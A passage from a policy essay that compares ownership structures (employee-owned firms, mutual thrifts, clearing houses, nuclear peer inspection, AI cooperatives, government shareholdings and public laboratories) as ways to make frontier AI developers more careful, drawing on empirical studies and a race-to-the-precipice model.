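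Newer evidence is more favourable. *Establishments Which Adopt ESOPs Generally Become Safer Over Time* (Palis and Kruse, 2024) matched federal injury records from 2016 to 2019 with pension filings and compared 40,889 workplaces that had an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) with 212,044 that did not. After adjusting for industry, size, union status and working hours, it found that the ESOP workplaces had 0.44 to 0.66 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, which is 9–13% of the average rate.

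That comparison cannot show whether ESOPs make workplaces safer or whether safer companies are more likely to adopt ESOPs. Palis and Kruse therefore also followed 374 companies that adopted a plan during the study, and found a significant fall in injuries in the second year after adoption. But their data end in 2019, so only the earlier adopters had reached a second year. *Employee Ownership and ESOPs* (2025), an overview of recent research, repeats both findings.

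The sample also has little to do with workers' control. Five large public companies, including Walmart and Target, account for 44% of the ESOP workplaces. Their employees may own shares but do not run the companies. If the plans did reduce injuries, the cause may have been lower staff turnover or the workers' stake in the profits, both of which Palis and Kruse suggest.

Worker ownership has at best a modest effect on accidents that hurt the workers, so there is little reason to expect a large effect on accidents that hurt strangers. But if Grunberg's explanation of the plywood records is right, and people who own their workplace are more willing to report accidents, a worker-owned developer might tell the authorities about a dangerous test result that an investor-owned one would play down. That would be valuable even if the developer was no more cautious about its launches.

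### Savings banks and credit unions

American savings banks, known as thrifts, allow a cleaner comparison of owners because thrifts owned by their depositors, called mutuals, follow the same regulations as those owned by shareholders. Both kinds also have government-backed deposit insurance, which covers much of the cost if they fail. Shareholders can therefore profit from risky loans that succeed and leave others with most of the loss from loans that don't. Limited liability gives the owners of an AI developer the same incentive to take risks.

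A mutual has no separate group of shareholders who could gain at the depositors' expense. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, predicted that mutuals would take less risk for this reason. From 1982 to 1988, a period of widespread thrift failures, profits varied more at shareholder-owned thrifts than at mutuals. Mutuals that converted to shareholder ownership also put more money into risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

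In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other sold shares and only then adopted a riskier strategy, which eventually bankrupted it. Its controlling shareholders still received large payouts. The timing suggests that ownership mattered, although managers who already wanted to take more risk might convert their thrift for that purpose.

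The same pattern appeared in the next crisis. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 small and medium-sized thrifts, 743 of them mutuals. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals failed, compared with 11.5% of the shareholder-owned thrifts. Adjusting for capital, earnings, types of loan and the local economy narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. For an otherwise average thrift, shareholder ownership raised the estimated chance of failure by about 1.9 percentage points.

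Loans to property developers for land and construction were the most dangerous. Among thrifts with at least 20% of their assets in these loans, about a quarter failed. Balla and colleagues found that mutuals had expanded this lending less during the 2001–06 boom. Mutuals also grew more slowly and relied less on deposits bought through brokers. The difference on a fourth measure of risk disappeared after correcting for thrifts that had left the sample, mostly through takeovers.

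Depositors probably deserve little of the credit for mutual banks' caution. Most of them either don't vote or sign their votes over to the managers, who are hard to remove unless the bank is close to failure. The managers own no shares that would rise in value if a gamble succeeded, and they would lose comfortable jobs if it failed. Economists have long suspected them of overpaying themselves and running their banks inefficiently, but managers can do both and still be cautious. An AI developer run by secure, well-paid managers with no shares might be careful for the same reasons, whether or not its customers owned it.

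At credit unions, another kind of customer-owned lender, members do seem to pay attention. *Cobbler, stick to thy last* (Gomez-Biscarri, 2019) found that members withdrew deposits when their credit union sharply increased its business lending, which is riskier than its usual lending. Credit unions also looked after their borrowers in the recession after the 2008 crisis. *Banking on the Firm Objective* (Cororaton, 2019) estimated that credit unions' lending was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than that of comparable banks, and that they accepted lower profit margins to sustain it.

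All of this helps people who do business with the lender. A bank failure hurts both depositors and outsiders, so the depositors' interests are a fair guide to everyone's. In AI, customers' interests can differ from those of outsiders. Customers who owned a developer would want it to fix a chatbot that invented facts or leaked their files, but they might also vote for a more powerful model with fewer restrictions, and outsiders would bear most of the added risk.

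### Clearing houses and other businesses owned by firms

When two financial firms agree a contract that will run for years, a clearing house guarantees it to both. If one firm goes bankrupt, the clearing house pays the other. It uses the bankrupt firm's collateral first, then some of its own capital, then a fund to which all member firms have contributed, so careful members can lose money when a reckless one fails.

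Clearing houses used to belong to their members. Since the 1990s, most have brought in outside investors and become for-profit companies while "keeping members on the hook for losses", as *The Ownership of Clearinghouses* puts it. Cox and Steigerwald's *“Incomplete demutualization” and financial market infrastructure* describes the conflict that followed between owners and members. In 2018, one trader's default used up two-thirds of the members' fund at Nasdaq Clearing, which belongs to a listed company.

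Huang (2019), in *Central Counterparty Capitalization and Misaligned Incentives*, modelled the difference between the two kinds of owner. A for-profit clearing house earns a fee, f, on each contract, so it wants a high volume of trade, v. In a crisis it can lose no more than its own capital, K. If the chance of a crisis is q and each dollar of capital costs φ to hold, its expected profit when losses would exceed its capital is:

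f × v − q × K − φ × K

Every extra dollar of the clearing house's own capital, K, reduces this profit, so without regulation it holds none. It also demands little collateral, because collateral is expensive for traders and drives business away. Members who owned the clearing house would also count their own losses, and would have it hold enough capital and collateral to cover defaults.

Huang then looked at 44 clearing houses at the end of 2017. For-profit ones had put up roughly 60–70% less of their own capital than user-owned ones of similar size. The comparison covers a single date, so it cannot show what happened when a clearing house changed owner. For-profit clearing houses also collected more collateral in total than user-owned ones, so it is hard to say which kind was safer overall.

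Having money at stake may matter more than who the owners are. The for-profit clearing houses that raised their own capital by 1% demanded about 0.7% more collateral. Huang and Takats (2024), in *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, found that clearing houses with more of their own capital exposed to a member's default estimated their risks more cautiously. Other kinds of capital made no difference. A regulator could therefore make a for-profit clearing house more careful by requiring more of its own money to absorb losses before its members' money does.

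A clearing house that is already in trouble may gamble. *The Failure of a Clearinghouse* (Bignon and Vuillemey, 2017) describes one in Paris that collapsed in 1974 after letting a single member build up a huge position. By then the clearing house, like the failing member, stood to gain from holding on in the hope that prices would recover, so it was slow to sell the position.

Ownership by member firms did not prevent failures among America's corporate credit unions, which belong to ordinary credit unions and invest money for them. According to GAO (2012), which audits federal programmes for Congress, five failed between 2008 and mid-2011. They had held 75% of all corporate credit unions' assets and had put too much money into mortgage securities without government backing. Their members shared the losses, but this did not lead the members to stop the investments in time.

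### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear companies share oversight of their plants without sharing ownership. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects the plants. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, including the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

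INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know from experience what a badly run control room looks like. The team watches people work, interviews managers, and grades the plant from one (best) to five. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the companies' chief executives at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The plants' owners also have a mutual insurance company, which considers the grades when it sets premiums.

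Companies accept this because an accident at one plant hurts them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Three Mile Island led to expensive new rules for every reactor, and federal law makes each owner help pay for the damage from a serious accident at any plant.

INPO has worked best when a regulator has backed it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board only after the closure, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent the acid damage at Davis-Besse.

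AI developers have taken a few steps in this direction. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds independent safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about risks, though they have published few details. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that year. None of these steps involves regular inspections with grades that affect a company's insurance premiums.

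Trout proposes that Congress or another legislature require the leading developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, would cover them all. It could charge careless developers more, set conditions for cover, and pay for safety research that no company would fund alone. Trout doubts that such an insurer would form without a legal requirement.

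The release example shows how large the shared liability would have to be. If seven other developers had to pay the $700bn of damage that the releasing developer could not, its waiting would save them 2% of that, or $14bn. They could pay it the $4bn it would lose by waiting and still save $10bn. They would no longer gain from this deal if their combined liability were less than $200bn, or about $29bn each. The developers would also have to reward care, because a flat charge does little to encourage it, as Dubin and Rothwell's model of nuclear owners suggests.

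INPO had an advantage that a similar body for AI developers would lack, because in 1979 most electric utilities had a local monopoly and could reveal their weaknesses to a neighbour without risking losing customers to it. An AI developer's inspectors would come from rivals that would profit if its next model were delayed, so they might exaggerate a fault. They might also learn enough during the visit to copy the model's best features. Permanent inspectors who had never worked for a competitor would reduce this problem, but they would know less about how the newest models work.

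### Paying for an AI cooperative

Some cooperatives already build AI, but on a tiny scale. READ-COOP, a European cooperative founded in 2019, has more than 200 members, many of them archives, libraries and universities. It runs Transkribus, which trains models to read historical handwriting. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, a research and advocacy group in New York, made cooperative AI the theme of its 2025 conference. Supporters of cooperative AI mostly want communities to share data, computing power and smaller models. They are more concerned with who benefits from AI than with preventing a catastrophe.

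A cooperative developing frontier AI would have to raise far more money than its members are likely to have. To match the $81.3bn raised in Anthropic's public offering, 5,000 worker-members would have to put in about $16m each, or a million customers $81,300 each. Outside investors could supply the money, but under the usual rule of one vote per member, an investor who put in $10bn would have no more say than one who put in $100, and quite possibly no vote.

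Cooperatives can still grow large. Balla and colleagues put American credit unions' total assets at $2.3 trillion. But those assets belong to thousands of separate institutions that grew over decades, mostly with deposits that members can withdraw. A frontier developer needs money that it can spend on chips this year and may never recover.

American mutual thrifts have found a partial solution. For most of their history they could add to their capital only by saving their profits or converting to shareholder ownership. Since 1987, a mutual has been able to put its bank into a subsidiary and sell a minority of the subsidiary's shares to investors, while the depositors' organisation keeps the majority. Balla and colleagues found 67 thrifts with this structure in 2006, only one of which failed in the next seven years.

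Those hybrids did behave somewhat more like shareholder-owned thrifts. The typical hybrid had less capital than other mutuals, grew faster, and lent more to property developers, but it was still more cautious on all three measures than the typical shareholder-owned thrift. A worker-owned AI developer could copy the structure and sell up to 49% of its shares. But if it then needed another $80bn every year or two, investors could demand more control each time, just as OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers have asked for concessions in return for their money.

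### A laboratory owned by rivals

Large companies are the only private members who could easily fund a frontier laboratory. Eight developers could raise $80bn for a jointly owned one by contributing $10bn each, which would make a consortium the most practical kind of frontier cooperative. Its members could agree to train their most capable models only at the shared laboratory and compete to sell products built on them.

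This would pool money and could also make an accident less likely. If a single laboratory replaced the eight developers in the earlier calculation and was only as careful as each of them had been, the chance of an accident would fall from 21.6% to 3%. However, an accident might do more damage if every product relied on the same model, and the benefit would shrink if a ninth developer stayed outside and raced ahead.

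Antitrust law is the most obvious obstacle. Felstead lists four worries about cooperation between AI developers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market, and sharing commercially sensitive information. If a joint laboratory delayed a model, a court could find it hard to tell whether the delay was for safety or whether the members were acting as a cartel to keep selling their old product. In 2024, US agencies withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may collaborate.

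Existing antitrust law allows some cooperation between companies. Since 1984, American companies have been able to register joint research projects with the government, which protects them from triple damages if someone wins an antitrust suit against them. Felstead suggests building on frameworks of this kind. They are better suited to a shared testing centre than to a joint monopoly on the most capable models.

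The objection is also about safety. Greenberger argues in *Diversifying Clearinghouse Ownership in Order to Safeguard Free and Open Access* that clearing houses dominated by large dealers put profit ahead of prudent risk management and shut out smaller firms. An AI consortium could also shut out smaller firms by writing safety rules that only its members could afford to meet. With no independent rival at the frontier, few outsiders would have the knowledge to challenge the consortium's test results.

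Governments could instead own the laboratory together. This would remove much of the antitrust problem and give their own citizens some representation, but people in other countries would still have no vote on a release that could harm them.

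## Government shareholdings in private AI companies

A government can also become a part-owner of existing developers. American politicians and AI executives suggested several ways of doing this in 2026. Their proposals differ mainly in whether the public would get voting rights as well as money.

### Three proposals

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most detailed proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. It would make companies with more than $200m a year in AI sales hand over half of their stock as a one-time tax. It covers developers of large models, as well as companies that run AI data centres, make chips for those centres or build advanced robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days.

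The companies would issue new shares to pay the tax. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition?*, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government, which would halve everyone else's stake. It would also have to give the government one new share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to staff.

The shares would go into a fund, and Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that this would at first provide more than $1,000 a year per person. A seven-person commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares.

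OpenAI has suggested a much smaller shareholding. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company discussed donating 1–5% of its equity to start a public wealth fund, after more than a year of talks with White House officials. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July Sam Altman floated the idea that every leading AI company should give 5%. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 5% would be worth about $62bn.

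President Trump has been vaguer. On 5 June he confirmed that he was considering government stakes and said "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Later that month he said the idea would make people rich (Hale, 2026, *It would make 'em rich*).

| | Stake | Votes | Money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
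| Sanders's bill | 50% of every class of stock, compulsory | Half, cast by the commission | Up to 5% of the fund's value a year | Public control of AI and a share of the wealth |
| OpenAI's offer | 1–5%, donated | None announced | Returns from the fund | A share of the wealth |
| Trump's idea | No size announced, voluntary | None announced | A share of the companies' gains | Partnership with the public |

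The US government still owned no part of the leading developers in early December 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies might challenge such a law as unconstitutional, and that the White House had released no details of Trump's idea by July.

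Trump's version may need a new law too. According to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, the administration acquired its stakes in other industries by using defence and chip-subsidy laws and by converting government loans into shares. A developer with no such grant or loan would have to donate or sell its stock to the government.

### How far half the votes would go

Senator Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that votes and an equal number of board seats would let the government block harmful decisions. Under the bill, the public's directors would have to promote public safety even when this costs the company money, and nobody could sue them for doing so. But they would also have to promote workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency, and the bill doesn't rank these goals. The directors might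 hold back a safe model because it would put people out of work.

With half the board's votes, the public's directors could block a proposal but could not pass one alone. This would give them a lot of power over budgets and share sales, which normally need the board's approval. However, managers can often release a model without a board vote, and the bill does not require one. To add that requirement, the public's directors would need support from the other half of the board, which could refuse. The public's directors could hold up the budget until management gave in, but this would be of little use a week before a launch.

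The bill might also weaken existing safety structures. Read literally, its provision covering half of every class of stock would include half of the special shares that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust use to choose directors. Neither body could then choose those directors on its own.

A lot would therefore depend on the commissioners. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. They could not own shares in the companies or work for one within five years of leaving. No more than four could belong to the same party. But the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers and the presidency could probably fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth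 Fund Act* describes one seat as for an expert in AI safety, but under the bill's wording, experience of developing or selling AI would be enough to qualify.

A fund that owned half of every American developer could in principle slow them all down together. In the earlier calculation with eight developers, extra care at one developer lowers the chance of an accident only from 21.6% to 20.0%. If all five American developers in the earlier ownership table took the same care, the chance would fall to 13.2%. But the bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates the behavior of competing companies, and a joint delay could well break that rule.

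### What dividends do to a regulator

A government that receives part of a company's gains has a reason to want the company to grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60bn, and that this incentive fits Trump's existing preference for light regulation. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government cannot stay neutral towards a company it partly owns, because it also taxes, investigates and buys from that company.

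The release example shows how strong this incentive would be. Waiting costs the owners a net $4bn and spares outsiders $14bn of harm. If the government owns a fraction s of the company, waiting costs it 4s billion dollars. If officials value each dollar of harm to outsiders at w dollars of public revenue, they will want the company to wait when 14w is greater than 4s.

| Government's position | Power over the release from its shares | Its loss from waiting | Weight on outsiders' harm needed to favour waiting |
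|---|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | None | $0.2bn | More than 1.4% |
| 50% with votes | Partial | $2bn | More than 14% |
| A veto and no dividends | Full, if the veto covers releases | Nothing | Any at all |

A small stake without votes therefore gives the government a slight reason to prefer weaker rules but no new way to stop a release. Officials would have to care very little about the victims for $0.2bn to change their minds. The federal government also already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so a 5% stake would raise its share of a company's profits only to about 25%.

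The political effect could be larger than this suggests. The government collects tax from every profitable company, whereas shares in OpenAI give it a reason to favor OpenAI over its rivals. Share prices also change daily, so politicians can take credit for a rise long before a safety rule prevents any harm.

Regular payments to voters would add to the pressure. In the release example, waiting lowers the company's value by about a thirtieth. If every company in Sanders's fund lost that much, a $1,000 payment would shrink by about $33. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that company dividends would fund the payments, but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund would take $350bn a year. The fund would hold half the stock, and other shareholders would receive the same dividends on the other half, so the companies would have to distribute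 about $700bn a year.

Companies may see a small public stake as a bargain. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, calls it potential "political insurance", because giving up some equity could cost less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. In the release example, giving away 5% of the company costs its investors $15bn, so they would gain slightly overall if this prevented four delays like the one in the example.

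Nobody has shown that OpenAI made its offer for this reason. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions goodwill and government contracts as possible motives, alongside Altman's stated wish to share AI's gains. In an interview published by Newsday (2026), Sanders suggested that supporters of a 5% stake hoped to "buy off the public".

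Kalash would reduce the conflict of interest by putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no votes and leaving safety to independent regulators. This seems sensible for a government that only wants money, but it gives up on using ownership to make AI companies more careful.

### What Washington did with Intel and US Steel

The United States government already owns a large stake in the chipmaker Intel, but the stake gives it almost no control. In August 2025 the Commerce Department converted $8.9bn of government support for Intel into just under 10% of the company's shares. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026).

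Days after the Intel deal, Trump wrote on social media that he would help companies that made such agreements and that he loved to see their share prices rise. His post is good evidence that a shareholding can make a president want a company to do well, but it does not show that the government relaxed any safety rule for Intel.

The administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) describes investments in Intel and in producers of rare earths and lithium as a way to secure supplies at home and in allied countries. Officials have also talked about getting a better return for taxpayers, but making dangerous companies more careful has not been a prominent aim.

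The government has the opposite arrangement at US Steel, where it holds a golden share. A golden share carries a veto over certain decisions but usually pays no dividend. British governments used them in the 1980s to keep some influence over companies they had privatised. Trump obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. It lets the government veto plans such as moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad or closing plants before agreed dates. While Trump is president, the veto belongs to him or someone he chooses.

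The veto proved useful within three months. US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its Granite City, Illinois, plant after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly warned the chief executive that Trump would block it. So a veto can change a company's decision quickly, even when its holder has no money at stake. But Trump's administration used it to protect jobs in a politically important industry. The published list of veto powers did not include workplace safety, and an explosion at the company's Clairton plant in Pennsylvania killed two workers in August 2025.

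A golden share in a frontier developer would have to cover model releases, and perhaps large training runs and transfers of model weights. It would avoid the constitutional fight over taking half of a company, but either the company would have to agree to it or Congress would have to impose it. The holder could block a release but could not hire security staff or replace a reckless chief executive.

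The holder of a golden share might also block too many releases. An official who would be blamed for an accident but would lose nothing from a delay might block a release even when society would be better off with it.

Governments can use vetoes for political ends unrelated to accidents. Chinese state funds have taken 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with special rights that appear to be mainly for overseeing online content. An American president with a veto over AI releases could similarly demand changes to a chatbot's answers about politics.

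### Deaths at politically connected Chinese companies

The American deals are all too recent to show how closer ties between a company and the government affect safety, but there is some evidence from Chinese companies. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied 276 listed companies in mining, metals, chemicals, oil and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted 1,332 worker deaths, using company reports, government records and, for a few companies, newspapers.

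They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or deputy mayor of the company's home city, or a provincial or national official of at least the same rank. The last three comparisons below cover only companies that gained or lost a connection during those years:

| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year per 1,000 workers | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Companies fined for pollution in a year | 7.1% | 17.0% |
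| Major safety violation reported, years without deaths | 0% | 4.6% |
| Major safety violation reported, years with deaths | 16% | 15.8% |

After adjusting for company size, profits, industry and province, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate about three times as high at connected companies. When they compared each company with itself as connected executives came and went, having a connection was associated with more than double the death rate.

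Fisman and Wang think former officials kept inspectors away until somebody died. The connected companies were more profitable, which suggests that incompetent management was not the main problem. In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, their share prices fell by about eight percentage points more than those of other companies, perhaps because investors expected the connected companies to lose their protection. The evidence on inspections is weaker, since the gap in reported violations in years without deaths could be due to chance.

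Tying officials' promotion to safety targets seems to have helped. In provinces that did so, the death rate at connected companies fell by 86% afterwards, compared with 30% at other companies. But connected companies also received fewer pollution fines than before, which may mean they started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

The study measures executives' careers, so it is not a direct test of government shareholdings. Companies may hire former officials for reasons that also affect safety. Fisman and Wang recorded how much of each company the state owned, and adjusting for this did not change their result. The size of the state's stake did not consistently predict deaths.

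This weakens the argument that government shareholdings are dangerous in themselves. The greater danger may be personal influence over regulators, which AI companies can already get by hiring former officials. A government shareholding could increase that danger by giving executives and officials more reasons to deal with one another. Sanders's bill would stop commissioners from taking jobs at AI companies for five years, but it has no such rule for officials at the agencies that regulate those companies.

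### What the state can do without shares

On 12 June 2026, six days before Sanders introduced the bill, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, although the government owned no part of the company. Export controls normally let the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

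An executive order that month had asked developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that senior officials had been discussing stakes in AI companies before the dispute with Anthropic.

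The government can already stop a release, so a 5% stake would only have lost it money when Anthropic withdrew the models. Using half the shareholder votes would have taken longer than issuing a Commerce Department order.

Shares that carry board seats could help more with what happens before a release, such as the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But a public director, like Anthropic's trustees, would need to know what to ask about. Trained inspectors with a legal right to enter the company would probably learn more than a director who attends occasional meetings.

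Ownership could also make the government's decisions easier to see. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Secrecy is particularly worrying when officials have so much discretion. Earlier in the year, the government had quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders have reason to ask whether a later order against the company was about safety. However, Congress could require regulators to publish their reasons without the government buying any shares.

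### Supporters and opponents

Wilkins and Tucker, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, think critics of public shareholdings have focused too much on whether these amount to socialism. They think the important question is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public life. They also criticise Trump's deals for involving almost no public debate. They point out that public stakes are common in other rich countries, and give Volkswagen as an example.

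Volkswagen gives little reason to think that a government shareholding makes a company safer. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, and two seats on the supervisory board. The state did not prevent Volkswagen from fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, which the company admitted in 2015. The office of Stephan Weil, the state's premier and a member of the board, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech about the scandal before he delivered it to the state parliament. He later defended this as a check for factual and legal errors. Other car makers without a public shareholder also cheated, so the stake probably didn't cause the fraud, but the state's votes and board seats were not enough to uncover it.

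Opponents object to small stakes as well as large ones. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical ideas to support, which would harm competition, innovation and free speech. The American Action Forum adds that companies could use the government's directors on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new rivals.

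These arguments are mostly about growth and freedom, and a slower industry might be safer. But favouritism could also harm safety if the government protected a careless developer because it was a shareholder. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. A tax could raise public money without tying it to the share prices of a few companies, and a testing rule would also bind developers in which the government had no stake.

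Sanders doubts that Congress will stand up to the industry, and complained to reporters that AI companies can spend heavily against their political opponents. Their ability to do so makes strict rules harder to pass. It would also make it harder to appoint a strong commission, because congressional leaders would choose the candidates and the Senate would have to confirm them.

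## A publicly run developer and the race between developers

A government that buys shares in AI companies leaves the same companies competing with one another. If it ran a developer itself, it could change the number of competitors and how much each one minds losing. Those changes may affect safety more than the government's own attitude to risk.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a public laboratory operating alongside the private ones. This adds a competitor if the public laboratory gets close enough to the frontier to worry the others.

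A government could instead nationalize existing companies. Schneier and Sanders would nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them, which looks unlikely after Anthropic's record share sale in November. They would split each company, moving research to bodies like the US national laboratories, under the supervision of Congress, and having local or regional utilities run the data centres. They also want scientific cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs". If that meant merging the two companies' research, the race would have one fewer competitor, but Google, Meta and xAI would remain. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalization on safety grounds, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

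A single national project would go further and merge all of a country's frontier developers. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race for human-level AI, though it did not ask Congress to merge the companies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the fourth design, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. The partners would start by jointly funding one computing cluster and training one model. If that worked, the partnership would get first claim on each new generation of chips, and other developers would have to join it or build smaller models. Belfield expects this to reduce the number of frontier projects in the participating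 countries "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". China would stay outside, because the partners would fear spying.

| Design | What happens to the number of competitors |
|---|---|
| Public laboratory beside private ones | Rises by one, if the laboratory can keep up |
| Nationalization of OpenAI and Anthropic | Stays the same, or falls by one if the government merges them |
| One national project | Falls to one at home, with foreign rivals unchanged |
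| Allied project | Falls to one among the allies, with China unchanged |

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can overtake a more capable one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

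Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.4. The leader can then afford a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make winning worth about 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because it gives a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6. If the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by overtaking. In general, writing Δ for the lead, the leader's safety level is:

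s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

If enmity doubles to 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25.

The number of teams matters because a crowded race is more likely to have a close second. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, the average lead among n teams is µ/(n + 1). When µ is no larger than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ set at 0.4, it works out as follows:

| Teams | Enmity of 0.4 | Enmity of 0.8 |
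|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 88% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 8 | 89% | 94% |

These percentages are high because, with a µ of 0.4, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by skimping on safety. They are not forecasts, and the comparisons between them are more useful. Merging three teams into two lowers the risk from 75% to 67%, but if the merger also doubles enmity, the risk rises to 83%. Merging eight teams into two would reduce the risk even if enmity doubled.

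### Commercial and national rivals

A new owner therefore helps if it reduces enmity or the number of competitors, but does harm if it turns a commercial race into a national one. A company that comes second can still sell its models, and its staff can find other jobs, but a government that comes second may fear for the country's security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. A national race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

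But enmity may already be high. The same paper notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. If American and Chinese officials already see the present companies as national champions, taking them over might not add much to the enmity.

In the earlier calculation with eight developers, merging the five American ones into a national project would leave four and cut the chance of at least one accident from 21.6% to 11.5%. But if extra hostility made those four hurry so much that each one's risk doubled from 3% to 6%, the chance would be 21.9%, slightly higher than before the merger.

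A public laboratory alongside the private ones might have unusually low enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also applies to a single laboratory that doesn't mind losing. If that laboratory were in second place, it would never gain by overtaking, so it would put no pressure on the leader.

A public laboratory would be in a harder position if it were ahead. Whenever a rival cut its precautions to take the lead, the laboratory could regain it by cutting its own a little, while still being safer than that rival. That would seem better than letting the rival win, but the rival could respond by cutting again. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

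A public laboratory that cared about winning and fell behind could be dangerous too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were losing chose the unsafe option more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a simplified game face much lower stakes than ministers or laboratory directors, but the result fits the model, in which a close second team makes the leader cut corners.

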